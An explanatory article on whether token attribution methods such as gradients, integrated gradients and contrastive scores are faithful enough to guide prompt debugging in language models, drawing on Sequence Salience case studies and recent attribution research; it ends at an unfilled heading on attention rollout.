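# Are token attribution methods faithful enough to guide prompt debugging in language models?

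## Prompt debugging and what a salience map shows

Prompt debugging means finding out why a prompt leads a language model to an unwanted output and changing the prompt to prevent it. The prompt is all the text given to the model, such as instructions, worked examples, retrieved documents or a customer's question. Token attribution methods are meant to help with the diagnosis by giving each piece of the prompt a score, called its attribution score or salience, for its influence on a chosen part of the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the text, known as a salience map, and the developer considers editing the dark patches, where the scores are highest. Editing there is a good idea only if the output really depended on that text.

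Many developers work without such maps. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who write prompts used inside larger programs, such as the instructions for a travel-booking chatbot. They interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 change their prompts, surveyed 50, and listed 50 things a developer needs to know while making a change. They then checked 72 research and commercial tools against the list. No tool addressed 16 of the 50 needs, including four of the most important, and most developers found their answers by hand even where a tool existed. The earlier research they review describes the whole process as trial and error over many iterations. A salience map could shorten the search for the sentence to change.

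### From prompt to output

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

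The system then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce different outputs. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure. In the textbook example, the next step starts from "So long and thanks for all", and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The tokens already written, called the generated prefix, are therefore both the system's output and part of the input for every later token. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that because of this double role, attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies what they explain.

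Attribution research mostly works with logarithms of probabilities, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply while their logarithms add. The probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and its log-probability is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. For a prompt *x* and an output *y* made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here y₍<t₎ stands for the output tokens before position *t*. The sum is zero for an output the model was certain to produce and falls as the output becomes less likely. Many attribution methods explain this sum or one of its terms.

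Teacher forcing lets a developer compute the sum for an existing output. The developer feeds the model the prompt together with the fixed output and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that comes next, without the model generating any new text. The term comes from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always receives the correct preceding text in place of its own guesses. In attribution, though, the fixed text can be either the bad answer that the developer wants to understand or a good answer that the developer wishes the model had given.

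A prompt edit can change a token's log-probability without changing the model's output. Suppose an edit lowers the logit of "all" in the example from 1.2 to 1.0. The probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.39, and an attribution method could correctly attribute part of that drop to the edited words. But "all" is still more probable than "the", so under greedy decoding the model writes the same text as before. A developer usually wants a different output, but attribution scores also reflect changes in probability that are too small to produce one.

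The three main families of attribution methods are gradient, attention and perturbation methods. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the target is to very small changes in the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Attention methods use the weights that set how much the model draws on other positions as it processes each one. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace parts of the prompt and measure how the output, or its probability, changes. Gradients and attention weights require access to the model's internals, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that neither is available through the interfaces of proprietary models. Many developers can therefore use only perturbation methods.

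### A debugging session with Sequence Salience

The workflow of reading a salience map, editing the prompt and reading the new map took its current form in a Google tool. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which is a module of the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), an open-source platform for inspecting models in a web browser. The developer enters a prompt, gets a response and clicks on the part they want explained. The server then runs the model with teacher forcing on the prompt and response, takes gradients for the selected tokens only, and returns scores for all the tokens before them. The tool offers two gradient methods, which the team picked because they need little enough compute for interactive use. Since single tokens are hard to read, the tool can add up the scores within words, sentences, lines or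 paragraphs. Whenever the developer edits the prompt, the tool generates a new response and computes a new map.

The main example from Tenney and colleagues is an app that recommends dishes from a restaurant menu. Its prompt is few-shot, meaning it includes worked examples of the task. Each of the three examples lists what a user likes and dislikes, a suggested dish, an analysis of the dish and a recommendation. The developer tries the prompt on a user who likes cheese and cannot eat eggs, with quiche Lorraine as the dish. Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, correctly describes the quiche as a savoury tart with cheese and eggs, but its recommendation reads, "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

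The developer selects that recommendation and looks at the map sentence by sentence. One of the dark lines is the analysis in a worked example about onion soup, written for a user who dislikes onions. The analysis correctly warns that the soup contains cooked onions, but the recommendation below it is "You have to try it." The developer assumes this is a copy-and-paste error, corrects the recommendation in the example and reruns the prompt. The model now answers the quiche case correctly.

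The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* gives a longer account of the same session, which makes the map look less decisive. The instruction at the top of the prompt scored highest, although nothing was wrong with it. The analysis lines of the worked examples came next, led by the one about onion soup. That analysis was also sound, but the recommendation in the line next to it contradicted it, and a person had to read around the high score to notice. A developer who simply edited the highest-scoring segment, or the highest-scoring line among the examples, would have rewritten text that was correct. Pointing a reader to the area near the mistake would be valuable in a prompt of several pages, but with only three short examples it is less clear that the map saved anyone much time.

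After the correction, the heatmap "looks largely the same as before", according to the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial. This need not be a fault in the method. The model may well depend on the onion-soup example just as much when the example is right, and the score measures how strong an influence is, not whether it is good or bad. But it means the developer had to look at the new output, rather than the map, to see that the prompt was fixed.

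The rerun is also the better evidence that the wrong recommendation caused the problem. Jurafsky and Martin note that worked examples with incorrect answers can still improve results, apparently because examples mainly convey the task and the format. Here, though, changing the line changed the output, which is a reason to suspect it. But the developer tested only one user and one dish, and tried no comparison edit elsewhere in the prompt, so an unrelated change might have worked as well.

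In a follow-up, the developer adds two general principles before the worked examples, one of which requires the recommendation to say clearly whether a dish is suitable for someone with a dietary restriction. The model now answers that the quiche is not suitable, and Tenney and colleagues report that the principle and the model's own analysis sentence received equally high scores. The tutorial then moves the principles after the examples. The map changes greatly, with influence spread over all the analysis lines, but the recommendation keeps roughly the same meaning and is a little shorter.

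The arithmetic case, from the GSM8K collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is the most awkward for anyone who wants to use maps as a guide. A carnival booth takes $1,000 in five days and owes $105 for rent and ingredients. The prompt supplies all the intermediate answers, leaving only the final subtraction. Gemma sets it up correctly but answers $995 instead of $895. The map is diffuse, with similar scores on the two numbers and on all the earlier answers. The developer suspects the dataset's calculation annotations, special markers meant to call an external calculator, and removes them. The new map concentrates on the two numbers and the answers they came from, as one would hope, but the model still subtracts incorrectly.

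A developer who judged that edit by the map would have counted it a success. The tutorial gives similar evidence when the developer uses teacher forcing to map the correct answer, and the result looks much like the map of the wrong one. Gemma's smaller versions were weak at arithmetic, and current models do this kind of subtraction easily, but the example is still relevant to how developers read salience maps. Tenney and colleagues end it with the developer concluding that the model probably needs a calculator, based more on the repeated wrong answer than on the heatmaps.

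The tool's makers write that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior", and they offer the scores as heuristics for finding what is likely to matter. Their case studies demonstrate the tool but don't compare its users with developers who worked on the same prompts without a salience map.

Sequence Salience is still available, although its development seems to have slowed. In November 2026, the current version of LIT was still 1.3.1, which the package listing, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), dates to 20 December 2024. The code repository, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes LIT as a small team's research project, not an official Google product. Even so, Google recommends the tool for prompt work in its developer guidance, *Prompt debugging with LIT*.

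Google's setup guide, *LLM prompt debugging with the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) on GCP*, explains that developers can connect LIT to Google's proprietary Gemini models to generate text, but can compute salience only for models they host themselves. Google has tested the server with Gemma, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, and warns that other models may need adjustments. The default limit for prompt and output together is 512 tokens. Developers can raise it, and many would have to, because system prompts can be long. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Claude Opus 4's system prompt, which is 1,700 words.

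### Faithfulness and plausibility

The quiche map is easy to believe because it highlights lines about food and suitability, and a reader can explain why each would matter. But Gemma's recommendation may not have depended on those lines to the degree shown. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the reasons for it. The stakes are usually lower in prompt debugging, but a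 plausible, unfaithful map similarly leads the developer to edit the wrong text.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can establish whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They therefore want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgement and human-provided correct answers, since both bring in expectations about what the model ought to have used. A heatmap is better treated as a claim that certain parts of the input mattered more than others, which researchers can test by erasing those parts and observing how the model responds.

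Better performance by users doesn't show that a salience map is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every map misrepresented the model. In prompt debugging, a developer who rereads a prompt closely because part of it is highlighted may likewise find a real mistake, regardless of why that part was highlighted.

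They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which the explanation doesn't match what the model does. They ask instead for a graded measure of when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, perhaps only for certain models, tasks or kinds of input. Researchers have not agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and conclusions vary across tasks and models.

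### Three standards for "faithful enough"

For prompt debugging, the practical use is specific enough to suggest three standards of increasing difficulty.

The easiest claim to support is that a salience map's scores rank tokens better than chance. To check this, a researcher removes the highest-scoring tokens, measures how far the log-probability of the output falls, and compares this with the fall after removing the same number of random tokens. In a long prompt, most random tokens will be filler, so a method that did little more than distinguish content words from punctuation might pass this test.

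A harder standard is that the map locates the passage responsible for a failure. Testing this requires cases where someone already knows which passage is responsible, for instance because they planted it. The quiche map narrowly failed this test. The highest-scoring line in the examples was a correct one next to the mistake, and the instruction scored even higher.

An attribution method can do better than another on a deletion test yet locate less of the relevant evidence. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested its attribution method of the same name on Qwen3-8B against six others, including a recent rival called FlashTrace. On RISE, a deletion test in which a lower score means that removing the top-ranked tokens did more damage, DeltaTrace had the best average on 10 of 13 tasks. The team also hid key facts among distracting text and counted how much of this evidence appeared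 in the top-scoring 10% of tokens. DeltaTrace recovered more of it than FlashTrace on all six of these tasks, by between 5.67 and 24.33 percentage points. Yet on the three that asked the model to look up several keys at once, FlashTrace did better on the deletion test, scoring 0.35 against DeltaTrace's 0.43 when there were eight keys. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human expectations applies to evidence recovery in general, but it is less of a concern here because the model could hardly have known the hidden facts from anywhere else.

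The most demanding standard is that maps lead to edits that improve the model's behaviour. A fair test would compare developers with and without the map, and try their edited prompts on new inputs as well as the one that failed. This is what developers ultimately care about, but it measures more than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter would help its users while misrepresenting the model every time. And if Gemma could not do the subtraction, even a perfectly faithful map of the carnival problem would have given the developer no wording to fix.

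## Choosing the output to explain and the tokens that can receive credit

A developer has to decide what the scores should explain before computing them. In the quiche example, Gemma first wrote an analysis of the dish and then a recommendation that depended on both the prompt and the analysis. A salience map could explain one word of the recommendation or the whole sentence, and it could score the prompt alone or the analysis as well. The tool built by Tenney and colleagues scores everything before the selected words, including text the model wrote. The developer can rewrite the prompt but not the analysis, so it matters whether a high score falls on the prompt or the analysis.

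### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores need an Attribution Contract, a statement of five choices that together determine which question the scores answer:

- the score, which is the number that the method explains, such as a token's logit, probability or log-probability;
- the fixed text, which stays in the model's input and still affects the output, but which the method doesn't vary and so gives no credit;
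- the target, which can be a token, a phrase or the whole answer;
- the generation process, since some models do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model can start from a masked text and fill it in over several rounds, so a developer could also ask which round settled on "Paris" as the capital of France;
- the eligible tokens, which are the ones that can receive credit.

In Nguyen's example, a user asks for a French translation of "The dog is black", and the model answers "Le chien est noir". One could reasonably ask at least three questions about this answer.

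| Question | Target | Fixed text | Eligible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the tokens so far helped the model predict "noir"? | "noir" | none | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt tokens explain "noir", given the words before it? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Which prompt tokens explain the whole translation? | "Le chien est noir" | the translation | the prompt |

For the next-token question, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words narrow down what can follow. If the developer holds them fixed, the credit moves to "black", and both attributions can be correct. For the whole-span question, the developer uses the summed log-probability of the translation, which can be computed by teacher forcing.

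Holding the prefix fixed can understate the influence of an instruction. By the time the model reaches "noir", the sentence is already in French, so the instruction to translate may get little credit for that word, although the model would be unlikely to have written French without it. Explaining the whole span should give the instruction more credit, because the span includes "Le", which the model generated before it had written any French. But adding up each token's direct dependence on the prompt still leaves out any influence that passes through earlier generated tokens, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

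### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document doesn't contain. The developer computes an attribution map for the invented word and finds most of the credit on the few words of summary just before it, and very little on the document. The map explains how the model predicted that word from all the text before it, and recent words are nearly always good predictors of the next one. The low credit on the document therefore doesn't show that the document played no part or that the model made the fact up from its own text. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit on generated tokens as if it settled how much the prompt mattered. To find out which part of the document led to the invention, the developer has to hold the summary so far fixed and let only the document receive credit.

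The two questions lead to different repairs. Credit on the generated text suggests changing how the model generates, for instance its decoding settings, while credit on a passage of the document suggests rewording or removing that passage. A developer who commits the fallacy might keep adjusting the decoding settings when the problem is an ambiguous sentence in the document.

To measure the effect, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open-weight model, answer 120 factual questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen then explained the logit of each generated token using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. When every token was eligible for credit, the generated prefix received 29% of the attribution on average, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat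 template, the tokens that mark where messages begin and end. Much of that 36% fell on the first token in the text, an attention sink that draws a lot of attention and attribution but carries little content.

These group totals also depend on how many tokens each group contains. The answers were also short, at up to 16 tokens, and the prefix probably takes a larger share in longer ones. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) recomputed attribution for each token of a continuation and found that the original text dominated at early and middle positions, while the share of the model's own text grew steadily.

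Nguyen then held the generated prefix fixed and scored the prompt again. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order, and only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same. So with integrated gradients, a developer can't get the prompt-conditioned map by ignoring the scores on generated text.

This result doesn't carry over to every method. Integrated gradients starts with all eligible tokens blanked out and restores them together, so the prompt's scores depend on whether the prefix also starts blank. A plain gradient measures sensitivity to each token with everything else at its real value, so holding the prefix fixed doesn't change those sensitivities, and the developer can just hide the prefix scores.

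Many tools also let developers exclude tokens that would clutter the map. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial for a widely used attribution library, skips the first token in the text. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes punctuation and formatting marks. Excluding tokens makes sense when an attention sink is so dark on the map that every other token looks pale, but formatting can also cause failures. In the carnival problem, the developer suspected the calculator markers in the worked examples, and a filter for formatting marks could have hidden them.

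### Logit, log-probability or probability

The choice of score affects which prompt tokens get credit, even though a token with a higher log-probability always has a higher probability. With the target and the eligible tokens unchanged, Nguyen found a rank correlation of 0.57 between the maps for the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. The top five tokens overlapped by between 43% and 60%. Nguyen's list of standard settings names the log-probability as the score for next-token questions, but the main experiments use the logit.

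The difference between the logit and the log-probability follows from softmax. Writing *z* for a logit and *p* for a probability, the gradient of the log-probability of token *a* is

∇ log pₐ = ∇zₐ − Σᵥ pᵥ ∇zᵥ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A prompt token that raises every logit equally gets credit for the logit of *a*, but none for its log-probability, because it does nothing to help *a* against its rivals.

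The gap between log-probability and probability, the lowest of the three correlations, comes instead from how integrated gradients combines gradients. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by pₐ, so a plain gradient would rank the tokens identically for both scores. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points, each with a different pₐ, so the order can change.

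These results come from one attribution method, short factual answers and mainly one model, OLMoE. Integrated gradients is numerically unreliable on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so some of the changes in the rankings may be noise. The experiments also don't show that any of the rankings would have led a developer to a worse edit.

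Some evidence about which score to prefer comes from image classifiers. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment on nine networks. Small pixel changes guided by the gradient of a class's logit raised that logit, while changes guided by the gradient of the probability raised the probability and the accuracy. For most gradient methods, explaining the probability amounts to explaining the logit minus a weighted average of the rival logits. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the rivals of "all" would have weights of 0.59 for "the", 0.26 for "your" and 0.15 for "that". In the experiment, changes guided by the difference between the correct class and only its strongest rival also raised the probability and the accuracy.

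Sometimes no single output token is the right thing to explain. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) applies the same gradient calculation to one token's logit, the whole probability distribution or the model's confidence. In one example, Llama 3.2 could translate a line of Dante in many ways, so an attribution map for any one word would explain a fairly arbitrary choice. A developer whose prompt gives a different answer on every run has a similar problem, and might learn more from a map for the distribution or the confidence.

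### Explaining the wrong token against the right one

Usually, though, the developer knows what the model should have written and wants to know why it wrote something else. Contrastive attribution uses the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the right one as the score to explain. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced it for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary map gives most of the credit to "from", which mainly indicates that a verb ending in "-ing" comes next. The contrastive method credits "dog" when explaining why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when explaining why it wrote "barking" instead of "walking".

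The calculation is easiest to see with deletion. The score of prompt token *i* is

(z_wrong − z_right) with the full prompt, minus (z_wrong − z_right) without token *i*

A positive score means the token pushes the model towards the wrong word. If deleting a token lowers both logits by 0.5, its ordinary score is 0.5 and its contrastive score is zero. Yin and Neubig give equivalent versions for two gradient methods.

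With a contrast, the developer also doesn't have to choose between logits and log-probabilities. The softmax total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the difference in log-probabilities equals the difference in logits. A difference in probabilities is different, and Inseq's *Step Functions*, the documentation of an attribution toolkit, lists functions for both. Contrastive scores also relate more directly to what the model writes, because greedy decoding no longer picks the wrong token once the difference drops below zero.

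In the carnival problem, the attribution maps for the wrong answer, $995, and the correct answer, $895, looked alike. This may be because both maps mostly reflect what the answers share, such as being a dollar amount in a sum about rent. Contrasting "9" with "8" at the first digit would subtract the shared part.

Yin and Neubig tested their maps on sentences where grammar rules identify the word that should decide the next one, such as a plural subject that calls for "themselves". Contrastive maps matched these words better than ordinary maps, which didn't always beat random scores. This partly tests plausibility, because it assumes that the model relies on the same words a linguist would.

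They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient map and 65.6% with a contrastive gradient map. In cases where the model had chosen the wrong word, which matter most in debugging, accuracy was 48.3% without a map and 52.3% with a contrastive map, compared with 50% for random guessing.

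Contrasting one answer with another may add little when there are few possible answers. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and non-contrastive maps for models trained to classify text. For positive or negative sentiment, the maps had a correlation above 0.99, probably because explaining one of two classes already means explaining it against the other. For five medical occupations, both kinds of map agreed about equally well with the words people had highlighted. A prompt that sorts emails into "urgent" and "not urgent" may therefore gain less from a contrast than one that produces free text.

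### Finding the first wrong token and an alternative

To set up a contrast, a developer chooses a position in the output and two tokens to compare there. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs for hundreds of failures of small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. A developer can follow much the same procedure by hand.

The developer starts with the earliest token at which the answer goes wrong, since later errors may only follow from it. In one case, the prompt forbids commas and the model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, so the comma is the first wrong token. In other failures, the first wrong token is harder to identify. Gemma's recommendation about the quiche began "You might not like it". A proper warning could also have started with "You", so "might" is perhaps the better token to explain.

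Tan and colleagues asked four language models to find this token independently. At least two of them chose the same token in 56% to 74% of failures, depending on the benchmark, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%. Even capable models often disagree slightly about where an answer goes wrong, so a developer should probably try the neighbouring tokens too.

The developer next looks at the model's ten most probable tokens at that position, puts each plausible one in place of the wrong token and lets the model continue. The highest-ranked token that leads to a correct answer becomes the alternative. For the forbidden comma, it was "and". If none of the ten works, Tan and colleagues look at the candidates of a larger model from the same family, and if those fail too, they choose a token by hand. They also require the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 higher than the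 alternative's, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Smaller gaps can be unreliable, because running the model at a different numerical precision can shift them by about 0.5.

Software can help with the search. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a tool that shows two responses side by side, with the probability of each token and its alternatives, and jumps to the positions where they differ. A developer could use it to compare a bad response with a good one, but only the first difference is a natural candidate for the token to explain. The tool compares tokens by position, so one extra word can misalign everything after it. In the published example, two responses to the same prompt differed at 281 positions, and it would make no sense to treat each difference as an error.

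Tan and colleagues found a usable pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, 21% in instruction following, 20% in coding and 17% in long agent tasks. The most common obstacle was that no alternative token let the model recover, except in coding, where it was more often impossible to identify the first wrong token. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a stronger model would probably recover more often after a correction.

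A developer can also use a reasonable alternative, even if it isn't the best one. For each of 12 failures, the team tried three other contrast pairs. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed the same. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and included only failures that already had a good pair.

### Failures spread over a whole answer

A reply that is too curt or a summary that leaves out a deadline has no first wrong token. The simplest approach is to explain the log-probability of the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses the sum over the answer's tokens, while *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the average. For a fixed answer, both give the same ranking. But the resulting attribution covers everything that made the answer likely. If a customer complains about a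 broken kettle and gets a correct but curt reply, much of the credit will probably go to the details of the complaint, because the reply repeats them. An instruction to keep replies short could be the real cause of the curtness and still rank below those details.

A contrast can help here too. The developer rewrites the reply in the right tone, changing as few words as possible, then uses teacher forcing to explain the log-probability of the curt version minus that of the polite one. The kettle appears in both, so its influence should largely cancel. Captum accepts any text as the target, and Inseq can contrast two texts, but by default Inseq matches their tokens one to one, which misaligns them if one version has an extra word. When the versions differ in length, summing over their tokens can also rank the prompt tokens differently than averaging does. Tan and colleagues leave contrasts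 between phrases or reasoning steps to future work, so there is little evidence yet on how well this works.

When the model omits a sentence, the developer can choose the point where it belonged and contrast the token the model wrote there with the first token of the missing sentence. The developer can also insert the sentence and explain its log-probability. Low or negative scores on the passage that mentions the deadline would suggest that the model made little use of that passage.

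Developers who can see only the model's text need a score computed from that text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues change part of the prompt, let the model write a new answer and convert that answer into a number, for instance by measuring its similarity to the original. The choice of measure affects how the parts of the prompt are ranked. Rankings from two of their measures had a correlation of 0.75 on news summaries and 0.83 on question answering, while rankings based on log-probability clearly differed from the rest. They recommend using log-probabilities when available because those rankings held up best across different ways of testing. Yet in their survey of 88 practitioners, more people judged the maps based on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, to be faithful, although such judgments are evidence only of plausibility.

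Any change to the answer can affect its similarity to the original, including a new fact or a different order of sentences, so a developer studying tone would do better to have a classifier or another language model rate the politeness of each new answer and use that rating as the score. Nguyen points out that generating a new answer shows what the model would write, while rescoring the old one measures how probable the existing text was. If the model samples its tokens at random, the developer also has to average the ratings of several answers for every change to the prompt.

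## Scores from gradients, attention and relevance propagation

Once a developer has chosen a target, an attribution method gives each token a score for that target. Gradient, attention and relevance methods compute these scores from values inside the model. Most need only one or two passes through the network, regardless of prompt length, which makes them fast enough for interactive tools.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The result at the last position determines the logits for the next token. The computation from prompt to logits is called a forward pass. A backward pass runs in the opposite direction and calculates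 the gradient, which is the rate at which the target would change with each number in the embeddings.

### Gradient norm and gradient times input

The simplest score is the size, or norm, of a token's gradient. If xᵢ is the embedding of token *i* and *f* is the target, the score is

Sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ f‖

where ∇ᵢ f has one entry for each number in the embedding. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compute the norm as a sum of absolute values or a sum of squares. With either version, the scores of several tokens add up to a score for a word or sentence.

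Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products:

Sᵢ = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ f

Suppose a token's embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3). The gradient's norm (as a sum of absolute values) is 0.8, and gradient times input is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the first entry of the gradient were −0.5 instead, the norm would still be 0.8, but gradient times input would be −1.3. The norm therefore can't show whether a token supports the output or works against it, which the sign of gradient times input is meant to indicate.

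Both methods take one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients for every token in the prompt. It can also cover a whole answer, because the gradient of a sum of log-probabilities is the sum of their gradients.

Their main weakness is that a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, whereas a developer usually deletes or rewrites whole words. Suppose a target depends on one input as f(x) = min(1, 2x), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 1 the gradient is 0, so both methods give the input a score of 0, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the target from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. Something similar could happen with an instruction so clear that wording it slightly more strongly would make no difference, even though removing it would change the model's behavior considerably.

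Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, meaning they can differ a lot between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad is meant to reduce this noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) reports that it did not solve the problem for large transformers.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons why gradients in transformers fail to show what each input contributed. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread, so making them all 1% larger leaves its output almost unchanged. Gradient times input measures the effect of this kind of proportional change, so its scores across a normalisation step on its own add up to roughly zero, however important the numbers are.

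### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by looking at gradients along the way from a neutral reference input to the real one. With x⁰ for the reference input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ f(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

The model receives the reference input at α = 0, the real prompt at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The method averages the gradients over these blends and multiplies the average by the difference between the real and reference embeddings. For f(x) = min(1, 2x), with a reference of 0 and a real input of 1, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient and the difference are both 1, so the input gets a score of 1, which matches the drop in f from removing it.

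Software can only sample the path at a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points (0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), two of the gradients in the example are 2 and three are 0, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points it is 0.96. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, teaching material on attribution, gives 50 to 300 passes as the usual number. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used only 16 to save memory.

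The attraction of the method is a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the target for the real prompt and the target for the reference input:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x⁰)

If the logit is 8 with the prompt and 3 with the reference input, the scores should add up to 5, and an instruction with a score of 2 accounts for 40% of the difference. But completeness only constrains the total, so a method that assigned all 5 points to the first token would also be complete.

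The scores also depend on the reference input. Bau Lab lists all-zero embeddings, padding or mask tokens, the average embedding and unrelated text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. A developer has no obvious way to find the best one. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because, in ordinary use, nobody has the correct attributions to tune the reference against. The path is also a problem because most points on a straight line between two embeddings don't correspond to any word. Some variants bend the path to stay closer to the embeddings of real words.

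### Completeness and expert routing

Completeness requires the target to change smoothly along the path, but in a mixture-of-experts model it may jump. A router in these models picks the few sub-networks, or experts, that process each token. As the input moves from the reference to the real prompt, the router can switch a token to a different expert, and the output may change abruptly. If the target stayed at 0 for the first half of the path and then jumped to 1, its gradient would be 0 everywhere except at the jump, so integrated gradients would attribute nothing to any token, however many steps were used.

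Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE with 60 questions. The residual, the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in the target, had a median of 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen then froze the routing, so that every point on the path used the experts picked for the real prompt. The median residual then fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. At 200 steps, freezing the routing reduced the residual on 57 of the 60 questions. The same code gave almost exact results on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely. In smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, the residual was also large and erratic, and freezing the routing changed it substantially but did not make it small.

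Holding the choice of experts fixed also changes what the scores explain. A word in the prompt might matter because it sends a later token to a different expert, and the scores leave that influence out. It is an open question whether scores with or without it are more useful to developers.

The incomplete scores were still somewhat informative. Nguyen removed tokens from OLMoE's input in order of their integrated gradients score and compared the effect with removing them in random order. The attribution ranking did better on 91% of targets. In the reverse test, where tokens are revealed one after another, it did better on 78%. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22), so a developer can't use it to pick out the maps with good rankings. A developer working with a mixture-of-experts model has reason to doubt any claim that an instruction accounts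 for 40% of an answer, but can still use the order of the scores as a hint. Beating a random order meets only the easiest of the three standards for prompt debugging.

Nguyen cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that even complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing on some concrete tasks. One of these tasks is identifying spurious features, which is fairly similar to a developer's search for the irrelevant phrase that misled a model.

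### Raw attention and attention rollout

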